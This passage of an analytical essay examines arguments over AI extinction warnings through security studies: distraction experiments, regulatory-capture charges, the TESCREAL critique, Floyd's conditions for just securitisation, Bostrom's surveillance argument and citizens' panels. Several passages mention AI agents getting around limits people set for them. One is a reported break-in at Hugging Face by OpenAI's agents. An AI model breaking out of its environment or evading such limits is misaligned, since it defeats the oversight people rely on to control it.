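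| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction warnings distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen, but only one of the seven did. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. In the February experiment, reading about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm too.

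Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harms include the end of humanity. Perhaps they did not take the extreme outcomes seriously, or used the top of the scale for anything bad.

These are good experiments, with large samples and preregistered hypotheses. They are strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. Participants also didn't have to choose between dangers when rating them, and the distraction charge is about that choice. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more careful than the article's title, concluding that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically"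 come at the expense of present ones.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, responded to the study by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. Hoes and Gilardi had studied distraction in individual opinion, and he distinguished this from distraction among the groups that lobby for policy. He did not think those groups had been distracted either, because campaigners on both present harms and catastrophe had gained from measures such as President Biden's 2023 executive order.

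### Meetings, money and airtime

A person can worry about two dangers at once, but ministers have limited time to discuss them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly notes that the experiments leave open how warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding, choice of experts and regulatory attention. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can draw attention away from harms researchers have already documented.

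Some evidence from 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement, suggests that funders kept supporting groups that work on AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three, almost four times as much per year. It also increased its yearly support for the research institute that Gebru founded. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects.

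In a simple statistical model of Google searches from January 2022 onwards, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. There was no clear effect for most other topics and people. Some other event could have influenced all of these searches, so the model is weak evidence of cause and effect.

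The charge fits the Bletchley summit better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction or catastrophe, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The British government explained that existing international and national processes could better address problems such as bias. Even so, someone who had come to discuss wrongful benefit decisions could do so in one of the four round tables at most.

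These figures do not show how much money or attention the same groups would have received if nobody had warned of extinction. The grants are reassuring, but foundations plan them long in advance, and 2023 was too early to see a slow change in priorities. There is therefore little evidence that the charge is true of public opinion, but some that it is true of particular meetings. Warnings of extinction probably draw little public attention away from other concerns anyway, since extinction came last in the message tests of October 2025.

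### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives draw attention to future catastrophes so that documented harms such as discrimination look small and only the makers of AI seem able to control it. Kayser-Bril wrote the article for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns against harmful uses of algorithms, and presents this strategy as new, unlike the one that cigarette companies chose in December 1953. The heads of several American companies met that month in a New York hotel to discuss evidence about smoking, and decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings. Other industries later copied them.

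The accusation also comes from the opposite political side. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that described AI as a "real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one company in it, shapes the rules for its own benefit. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

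Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would remove competition from start-ups and from models that anyone can download. Another critic quoted by Fortune blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the public's dislike of AI and feared that this would endanger American leadership. This adds an appeal to national interest by portraying a speaker who alarms the public as a danger to the country's position.

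Kayser-Bril thinks companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation, while Sacks thinks Anthropic does so to obtain it. Both could be right about different companies or different laws. But the warnings alone are poor evidence of either motive if people can read them both ways.

The details give Kayser-Bril's version limited support. Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who signed the pause letter, including Elon Musk, paused. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed that letter. They signed the later one-sentence statement, which asked for no specific action and fits the theory better. Kayser-Bril also notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated that statement in September 2023, praised American companies' voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence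 suggests a link, but the supporters of the Act's postponement in 2026 did not base their case on extinction. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

Companies normally play down the dangers of what they sell. Kayser-Bril notes that even the nuclear industry did so, and treats AI companies' warnings as an unusually cunning exception. Swoboda and colleagues instead doubt that the warnings are self-serving, because a company that frightens politicians risks stricter rules on the products it already sells. The export controls of June 2026 give their view some support, since they applied to Anthropic's models and not to its competitors', after Anthropic had warned about powerful AI for years. This does not prove that Anthropic never hoped to gain from regulation, because it could have had such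 a plan and failed.

Anthropic's public replies to the charge of regulatory capture mostly did not address whether the rules it favoured would hurt its rivals. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. Amodei wrote that AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics" and listed the company's work with federal agencies, as Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, adds that Amodei presented his views as close to those of Vice President JD Vance. These statements show that Anthropic wanted to be on good terms with the government.

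The text of SB 53, the 2025 California law that Anthropic endorsed, is a better answer to the charge. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and most start-ups are far below that threshold. A start-up that grew past it would face the same duties as Anthropic with less experience of meeting them, so the law may still favour established companies a little.

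The capture charge discredits the warning as well as the company only if the danger is too small to justify the rules, and nobody can establish that from Anthropic's accounts. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* asks only for "a modicum of skepticism" about Amodei's motives, which is reasonable. The same scepticism should apply to Sacks, a venture capitalist whose profession benefits when start-ups face fewer rules. He also raised an alarm of his own in June 2026, when he defended the controls on Anthropic.

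Profit also cannot explain warnings from people who have no company to protect. The signatories of the extinction statement included many academics, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google partly to speak freely. Academics have reputations and grants to protect, but they do not gain when regulation drives a start-up out of business.

### Is it a religion?

In 2023 The Washington Post published an article about students who feared an AI apocalypse. It called the risk "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses risk, objects to the article.

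Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a fuller argument about ideology in their 2024 article "The TESCREAL bundle". The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics and that their members helped start and fund the race to build artificial general intelligence. In their view, people who promise utopia through AI and people who fear extinction share the same assumptions. They would prefer developers to build systems that have a defined purpose and that engineers can test.

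This argument explains why some of the people who warned earliest about superintelligence also founded or funded companies that try to build it. It also raises a fair question about values. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a related criticism, that wealthy people in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

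To show that the warning is only ideology, a critic would need evidence that people would hold it no matter what happened, and that nobody outside these movements reaches the same conclusion. The evidence on the second point is mixed. The typical respondent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers did not rule out extinction, and most AI researchers do not belong to any of the seven movements, but they may have picked up ideas from people who do.

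Whether it is fair to say that no evidence could count against warnings about AI risk depends on the speaker. Someone who is certain that everyone will die may be hard to persuade with any evidence. But the usual argument includes the testable claim that capable AI systems will sometimes get around the limits people set for them. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supported that claim, while several years of powerful agents never leaving their test environments would have weakened it.

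Where an idea came from does not settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom", and some physicists suspected him of bringing the creation story into science. Astronomers settled the question in the 1960s by detecting radiation left over from the early universe.

*Big bang, low bar* also answers the complaint that the risk is hypothetical. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so a critic who calls the risk hypothetical still has to show that the chance is far smaller than that. Anyone could abuse this principle by inventing a disaster large enough to outweigh every other concern, so some evidence for the probability is still necessary.

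The ideological charge is strongest against particular arguments about what to do. If someone says that present suffering matters little beside trillions of future lives, listeners can reject this without knowing anything about computers. But a warning that AI might kill people alive today does not depend on longtermism. Bareis and colleagues' phrase "wishful worries" has the same limitation, since it describes why a forecast may attract people, not whether it is right.

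### Are the critics complacent?

People who fear extinction from AI can also dismiss their opponents by calling them insincere. In the essay quoted in eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*, Clark accused many people of "pretending that AI cannot threaten humanity". This implies that they already know AI can threaten humanity, which leaves them little to say in reply.

The strongest version of this charge rests on psychology and past forecasts. People find it hard to fear something that has never happened, and researchers who enjoy their work have a reason not to look closely at where it leads. Sceptics have also repeatedly said that AI could not do things it did soon afterwards. But the charge holds only if a critic is ignoring the argument for danger rather than rejecting it for reasons.

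Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, provide some evidence of how often speakers use such charges. They studied 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, executives and other public figures. Two language models broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third compared their results. Their catalogue of arguments about extinction contains 101 chains of reasoning from optimists and 115 from pessimists.

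| Charge | Side | Chains of reasoning | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of doom causes harmful restrictions and crowds out real concerns | Optimists | 4 | 4 |
| Talk of doom resembles a religion | Optimists | 1 | 1 |
| Talk of extinction comes from men anxious about their status | Optimists | 1 | 1 |
| Complacency and denial delay safety work | Pessimists | 6 | 6 |

Each side therefore used such charges in about one chain in twenty. The great majority of arguments were about AI itself, such as how fast it will improve and whether people can control it. Truong and colleagues also found that the two sides mostly disagreed about whether an advanced system does what its designers intend or develops abilities and goals that nobody planned. The two sides rarely disagreed about moral values.

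Calling critics complacent means losing arguments like the one between two of the guests. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, argued that AI will improve gradually, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe as they made jet engines safe, through decades of small improvements. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects catastrophe, replied in his own interview that nobody can control a superintelligence and that one failure could be fatal. Engineers learned from jet crashes, so LeCun's comparison fails if Yampolskiy is right about the single failure. This is a serious objection to LeCun's view that can be made without calling him ignorant.

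The podcast probably makes the debate look more polite than it is. Fridman chooses his guests, about 88% of them are men, and interviews that last two or three hours favour people who can explain themselves. An insult on social media often has no premises to extract. The catalogue's headings also group different ideas together. The four chains about doom and real concerns combine the distraction charge with a fear of over-regulation, and the six about complacency are partly about the general public rather than opponents in the debate.

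### Both camps feel shut out

Speakers on both sides think that attacks like these keep them out of the discussion. Critch and Krueger worried about this more than two years before ChatGPT. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, their 2020 report on technical research, lists a breakdown in people's ability to discuss the danger among the social conditions that could make extinction more likely.

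Critch and Krueger describe four ways discussion of AI risk could suffer. Too many false alarms could teach people to stop listening. The subject could become tied to political parties, as climate change has in the United States. Researchers could come to think that some information is too dangerous to share, which would make it harder to work together. Or people could associate the danger with films and stop taking it seriously. They also cite research suggesting that climate scientists understate their findings to avoid seeming alarmist, and want someone to check whether AI researchers feel able to speak honestly.

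This was a prediction, not a record of anyone's exclusion. Since then, the organisers of the extinction statement have said that people found it difficult to voice such concerns, and critics have compared people who voice them to a cult. But people who warn of extinction have also advised governments, won prizes and filled the programme at Bletchley. Some have suffered serious consequences for speaking, though mostly from company contracts and OpenAI's subpoenas rather than ridicule.

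People who work on present harms have more concrete evidence, such as a summit with 40 industry bodies and no trade union. Their complaint is strongest about access to governments and weakest about money and public concern, where the figures mostly contradict it. The evidence also does not show that people who fear extinction took their places. At Bletchley, companies had far more seats than campaigners against extinction. Each side resents the other, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that smaller present-day issues derailed the effort to prevent extinction.

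Critch and Krueger's fear about political parties has partly come true. In YouGov's polls, American conservatives were about as worried as liberals in 2023 that AI would end humanity, but by 2026 liberals were much more worried. Conservatives' answers had hardly changed, although prominent allies of a Republican president had spent much of the previous year calling such warnings a business strategy. Conservative worry might have risen without those attacks, but the polls contain no evidence that the attacks persuaded anyone to stop worrying.

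## When security language is justified, and how to leave it

An emergency response to AI can be a mistake even when the warning behind it is sincere and correct. People who accept that a model is dangerous still have to decide whether officials should deal with it through exceptional powers or ordinary law. If officials have already taken exceptional powers, someone has to work out how they can give those powers up.

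### Back to ordinary politics

*Reconstructing desecuritisation* (Hansen, 2012) starts from the 1998 book's definition of desecuritisation as moving an issue "out of emergency mode and into the normal bargaining process". In that process, people can disagree about what to do and who should pay. The Copenhagen School usually prefers desecuritisation, and E-International Relations quotes the School's view that security is "a failure to deal with issues of normal politics".

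Those in power decide what counts as a security problem, so they can use the label to protect themselves. Wæver doubted that anyone could easily prevent this, and compared asking for change under a regime that can invoke security to playing against an opponent who can rewrite the rules at any time. Security talk also tends to preserve whatever already exists, whether or not it is worth preserving. Wæver's alternative was "less security, more politics!"

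In his account, "security" and "insecurity" both describe a situation with a threat, and differ only in whether anyone has an answer to it. Desecuritisation aims at a situation in which people no longer ask whether they are secure, not one in which they live in fear. Danes and Swedes fought many wars, but most Danes today don't feel "secure" from the Swedish army, because they never think about it.

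Wæver was thinking of détente, the easing of tension between the Cold War blocs. Western governments that wanted change in Eastern Europe first reassured its rulers, which removed an excuse for repression. The two sides could then argue about which cross-border contacts were ordinary politics and which were interference. Wæver thought this softened the regimes, though it did not bring them down by itself.

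Hansen distinguishes four forms of desecuritisation. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

| Form | What happens | An example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Change through stabilisation | The conflict remains, but the parties stop treating every dispute as a matter of survival | The United States and China stay rivals but leave each other's medical AI research alone |
| Replacement | One threat leaves the security agenda and another takes its place | Officials stop warning about rogue AI and start warning about Chinese AI |
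| Rearticulation | People settle the danger or grievance behind the alarm | Governments agree on inspections they all trust and argue openly about the rest |
| Silencing | The issue drops out of politics, and people still at risk lose their voice | Officials call workplace surveillance a technical matter and stop hearing complaints |

Silencing closes the debate in another way, though it looks like a return to normal. Hansen cites Megan MacKenzie's research on Sierra Leone after its civil war, where women who had fought did not get the money and attention that male ex-fighters received.

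Technification can have the same effect. Hansen imagines an affordable cure for HIV/AIDS that lets officials treat the disease as a matter of routine management. This might protect the budget from a political fight that could revive fear of patients. But specialists would then make choices that other people could reasonably dispute, without public debate. Silence can also cause trouble later. Communist Yugoslavia suppressed discussion of the massacres that Serbs and Croats had committed during the Second World War, and in the late 1980s nationalists used those memories to rally people against each other.

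The end of the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models was closer to technification than to desecuritisation. The emergency measure ended, but decisions about new models moved into the testing framework, and legislators can't bargain over its rules because they are unpublished.

### Floyd's five conditions

Wæver thought no universal principles could tell people when to securitise. Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, disagrees. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, summarises a theory of "just securitisation" adapted from just war theory, the long tradition of argument about when and how states may fight. It covers measures that most reasonable people would normally find unacceptable because of the harm or violence involved. Such measures are permissible only if they meet five conditions:

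1. There is a real threat, likely enough to matter, to the survival or essential character of something.
2. The thing under threat deserves protection. Human beings always do. A state does only if it meets its people's basic needs to a minimum level and respects the needs of outsiders.
3. Those who raise the alarm sincerely intend to protect what they say they are protecting.
4. The expected good is greater than the expected harm, and only protection from the named threat counts as a good.
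5. The measures are more likely to work than less harmful alternatives.

Meeting all five conditions permits action but does not create a duty to act. *When is securitization morally required* adds that a duty arises only after milder measures have failed. Other rules require officials to aim only at the threat, do as little harm as possible, respect certain human rights, and stop once the threat has gone.

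Just war theory usually also requires that the person who starts a war have the authority to do so. Floyd drops this requirement because the Copenhagen School allows people outside government to securitise, and she thinks the second and third conditions already exclude alarms raised for selfish reasons. The criminologist Ian Loader, replying in the same symposium, finds it surprising that her theory does not require the audience's consent. This gap is serious for AI because a government or company could meet all five conditions without asking anyone who would suffer the consequences.

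Loader also doubts that frightened officials will stop to consult a list of principles. Floyd answers that in Britain a fortnight passed between Boris Johnson first telling people with coronavirus symptoms to stay at home and the legal start of lockdown. Brown (2025), in *The duty to secure and the Just war*, objects that Floyd's reliance on the analytical approach to just war theory limits where her ideas apply. Even so, the list is useful because it makes people say which fact they are relying on, which they often don't do in this debate.

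### An enforced pause and a crash programme

Two proposals about AI would break normal rules, so Floyd's conditions apply to them. One is an international ban on training models more capable than the best existing ones, with inspectors in data centres and force as a last resort against a country that refuses. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something close to this in *Time* magazine in 2023, when he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The other is a secret American programme to build superintelligence before China does, in which the government takes over companies' computers and staff. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation of a new Manhattan Project points in this direction. The conditions would not apply to milder versions, in which countries agreed on a pause and left alone those that refused, or Congress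 funded an American project through an ordinary vote.

The first condition is a real threat. For the pause, the threat is AI that escapes human control and kills or permanently disempowers everyone. Palladium's *Frontier Panic* quotes Yudkowsky's warning that without a shutdown "your families will die". The median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 put the chance of such an outcome at 5%, and Yann LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe step by step. Floyd's summary gives no number for "likely enough". Most people would accept 5% as likely enough for that outcome, but the figure is a median of guesses, and the break-in at Hugging Face does not show that losing control would be fatal.

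The case for the crash programme depends on a longer chain of claims. Superintelligence must be possible soon, it must give its owner a decisive advantage, China must be close to building it, and China must be likely to use it to destroy or dominate the United States. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 24% chance that all four were true. That might still be enough to justify the programme, but being confident in one claim is little reason to be confident in all four.

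Humanity easily meets the second condition, although Hobson and Corry would still ask who speaks for humanity. The United States can meet it as a state that provides for its people's basic needs, but only if it respects the needs of outsiders. A programme meant to stop another country from attacking might respect those needs, but one meant to give Washington permanent control over everyone else would not. China's leaders could also claim to be protecting their citizens, who deserve protection as much as Americans do, so the condition favours neither country in the race.

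Sincerity is hard to observe from outside. A company that has fallen behind might support a pause to catch up, and a contractor might support a crash programme for the money. One sign of sincerity is whether people still support a measure when it goes against their own interests. Another is whether they stop when the reason for it disappears. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany was not going to build a bomb, though most of his colleagues stayed.

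Proportion depends heavily on the first condition. If AI has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people and a pause would halve it, the pause would save 200 million lives on average, enough to outweigh a lot of delayed medical research. If the chance is one in 10,000, the same calculation gives 400,000 lives, fewer than malaria kills in a year. A pause that slowed the search for a malaria cure, or carried even a small risk of war between nuclear powers, could easily do more harm than good.

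*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. Under a wide variety of assumptions, the planner would pay a remarkable amount to reduce the risk, even when it is low. This is a good argument for spending more on safety research, but a weaker one for an enforced pause, because enforcing a pause with airstrikes would create dangers that funding research does not.

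Under Floyd's rule about what counts as a good, the crash programme can claim only protection from Chinese domination, not new medicines or economic growth. The risks to weigh against that protection are an accident in a hurried project and a Chinese attack before the project succeeds. Chinese deaths also count as harm.

Under the fifth condition, a proposal must be more likely to work than milder ones, but its chances need not be good. A pause with a 10% chance of working passes if testing rules, liability and export controls have only a 5% chance between them. It is unclear whether inspectors could detect cheating during a pause. Training the largest models takes huge data centres that are difficult to hide, but better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so inspection would become harder each year. Milder alternatives to the crash programme include guarding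 model weights and negotiating with China. A government project might also add little if American companies are already ahead.

The two proposals can hardly both be justified. As in the dispute over Aschenbrenner's essay, much depends on how hard AI is to control. Greater difficulty strengthens the case for a pause and weakens the case for a crash programme. On present evidence the crash programme has the weaker case, because it depends on more uncertain assumptions and also requires the technology to be safe. An agreed pause is easier to justify than an enforced one, because most of the harm comes from using force to impose it.

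Neither a pause nor a race has an obvious end. Governments could lift a pause once someone had shown that more capable systems were safe, but they would probably disagree about what counted as proof. A country that won the race would want to keep its lead. In the symposium, the legal scholar Fiona de Londras points to transnational counterterrorism, which has become very difficult to end because so many institutions depend on its budgets. An inspectorate or a national AI laboratory could also acquire thousands of employees with a reason to think the threat remained.

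### When ordinary politics may be too slow

The main argument for security language is that some dangers may not leave enough time for ordinary politics. Sears's 2020 article on existential security proposed that states and global institutions protect humankind, including future generations, through mutual restraint and resilience. According to Hobson and Corry, Sears thought security language could make politicians treat existential risks as more important and urgent. Ordinary politics gives every interest a chance to object, which works well when people can correct their mistakes afterwards. If a danger arrives within months and nobody can undo it, the delay could be fatal. The EU delayed its high-risk rules for longer than the gap between some generations of AI models.

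Wæver wrote that responsible people might occasionally have to securitise "in order to block the worst". His example was post-war Europe, where politicians presented the continent's own history of wars as the danger. They named no foreign enemy, and their warning helped stop neighbouring countries from raising many smaller alarms about each other. Someone could securitise AI in a similar way by warning against a repeat of the nuclear arms race, without accusing any country.

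The coronavirus pandemic also made scholars less sure that ordinary politics is always better. Floyd cites more than five million deaths and the success of lockdowns as grounds for thinking that emergency measures are sometimes permissible and perhaps required. But people could count the sick and the dead within weeks and see whether a lockdown was working. A government that restricted AI to prevent extinction would have no such feedback, because both believers and sceptics would expect a year without a catastrophe.

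The history of nuclear weapons complicates the argument about speed. Both superpowers accepted that they might be annihilated at any time, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Nuclear war was already treated as a security issue, so ordinary diplomacy cannot simply be blamed for the slow progress. Each government used the language of survival to justify keeping its weapons, and urgency made both act quickly but often in the wrong direction.

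### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considers how far the protection of civilisation might have to go. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

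Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when the stakes are highest, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

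Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands would try. To stop them, a government might make everyone wear a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI would examine the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. He thinks that once several cities had been destroyed, the public might also support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

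Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and says the article offers no overall judgement on surveillance or global governance, so "proposal", as critics often describe it, is too strong a word. He names some of the dangers himself, including despots nobody could overthrow and a world government that never allowed people to try anything else. He told Cherwell, in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, that the article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". But he chose to say little about the arguments against it, and he ends by advising people with influence to consider that fundamental changes in policing or global governance may be the only way to stabilise civilisation. An official who wanted more surveillance could use the article to justify it.

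The argument for watching everyone is also weaker for AI than for bombs that people could make at home. As long as the most dangerous models need large data centres, governments can monitor the chips instead of the whole population. That would change if somebody released a model that could help design a pandemic pathogen and ran on a home computer.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp responded to this kind of thinking in their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk". According to Hobson and Corry, they criticised Bostrom for confusing risk with security, which let the mere possibility of a future threat justify exceptional measures now. They also argued that research on existential risk needs democratic control. A small group with similar backgrounds and values had defined which futures counted as catastrophes and could end up advising governments on what everyone else should sacrifice to prevent them.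 Their point holds even if the group is right about the dangers, because expertise does not settle how much surveillance people should accept.

### Too much alarm

Security language can also fail to get its users what they want. Solovyeva and Hynek's *When stigmatization does not work* (2023) examines the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition formed in 2012 to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The coalition grew to almost 200 organisations and won support from thousands of experts and more than twenty Nobel Peace Prize laureates. After ten years it had still not secured a treaty, although earlier campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had each succeeded in less time.

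Solovyeva and Hynek blame "over-securitisation". The campaign brought in more and more supporters, which they call hybridisation, and deepened public fear by linking the weapons to familiar images from science fiction, which they call grafting. Both worked as publicity, but autonomy is harder to define than a landmine because it comes in many degrees. Missile defences already fire without human approval, and Israel's Harpy drone picks out radar stations by itself. The campaign blurred these distinctions by making people think of *The Terminator*, and governments that opposed a ban could dismiss it as fantasy.

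The argument is plausible, but there is a simpler explanation, and a calmer campaign might have failed too. Autonomous weapons could provide a large military advantage, and the states best able to build them had little wish to give them up. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty either. Landmine campaigners could also introduce diplomats to people who had lost their legs, while the campaign against killer robots was trying to prevent injuries that had mostly not happened yet.

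Solovyeva and Hynek ask whether it is time for a debate led more by experts and aimed at the minimum that all governments can accept. This might produce a treaty sooner, but it would move the subject from alarm to technification and exclude many of the people the campaign had brought in. People who warn that AI could cause extinction face a similar choice. Their subject is also hard to define and closely associated with images from films, and the message tests of 2025 suggest that frightening people more would not persuade them to act.

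### Managing AI as a risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend making the dangers of AI part of the ordinary work of government, with regulators managing them under transparent, common standards, as they do the risks from medicines and aircraft. Over the years, AI would move from riskification to plain politicisation. They think this suits international agreement better, because a government can admit that a risk is serious without declaring an emergency or naming an enemy.

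They accept that the plan needs trust between rival states and rules that keep up with the technology. They also concede that somebody would probably have to securitise AI before a government or an international agency could register, monitor and control all AI above a certain capability. So ordinary politics may be enough only for modest measures. This may be too pessimistic, since governments routinely license every nuclear reactor and airliner, though the nuclear rules grew out of a secret wartime programme.

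Responding quickly enough is harder. California's SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the state sued four months later. That is quick for a legal system but slow compared with AI development, and a lawsuit comes after the harm. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in an afternoon, but on a doubtful legal basis. Neither response is a good model for handling a danger that develops in weeks.

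Legislators could decide in calm conditions what officials may do in an emergency. A law might let a regulator suspend for thirty days any model that failed a published test, require the regulator to give reasons to a court, and end the suspension automatically unless the court renewed it. Officials could then act within hours without breaking any rules. Floyd suggests something similar when she asks whether principles of just securitisation should become law that courts can enforce. Such a law would still fail against a danger that nobody had thought to test for. It would also need agreement on the test, which OpenAI and Anthropic were still arguing about in December.

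### Asking the public

Floyd thinks a theory of everyday security management would have to make security more democratic, with wide deliberation on the measures. One way to do this is through citizens' panels, in which organisers choose ordinary people by lot, give them time and information, and ask for recommendations.

Taiwan held an online citizens' assembly in March 2024 on AI-generated scam advertisements, many of which used the faces of famous people. The government texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected about 450 people who resembled the population. They met in small groups and favoured making platforms verify who was paying for advertisements and share liability when people lost money to fraudulent ones. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with both kinds of rule.

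Belgium tried to widen the debate while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends between February and April 2024 to discuss what Europe should do about AI. They wanted AI to remain under human control and asked for more public education about it. But the European Parliament approved the AI Act in March, before the panel finished, so lawmakers had already made the main decisions.

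The Taiwanese panel had more influence partly because its question was narrow, ministers already wanted to act, and victims of fraud were easy to find. None of this is true of extinction, and 450 people would need a long time to understand why experts disagree about it. They could still say whether they would accept a two-year delay in new medicines to halve a 5% risk, and how much surveillance they would tolerate. Applying Floyd's fourth condition requires answers of that kind, and governments and companies now mostly supply their own.
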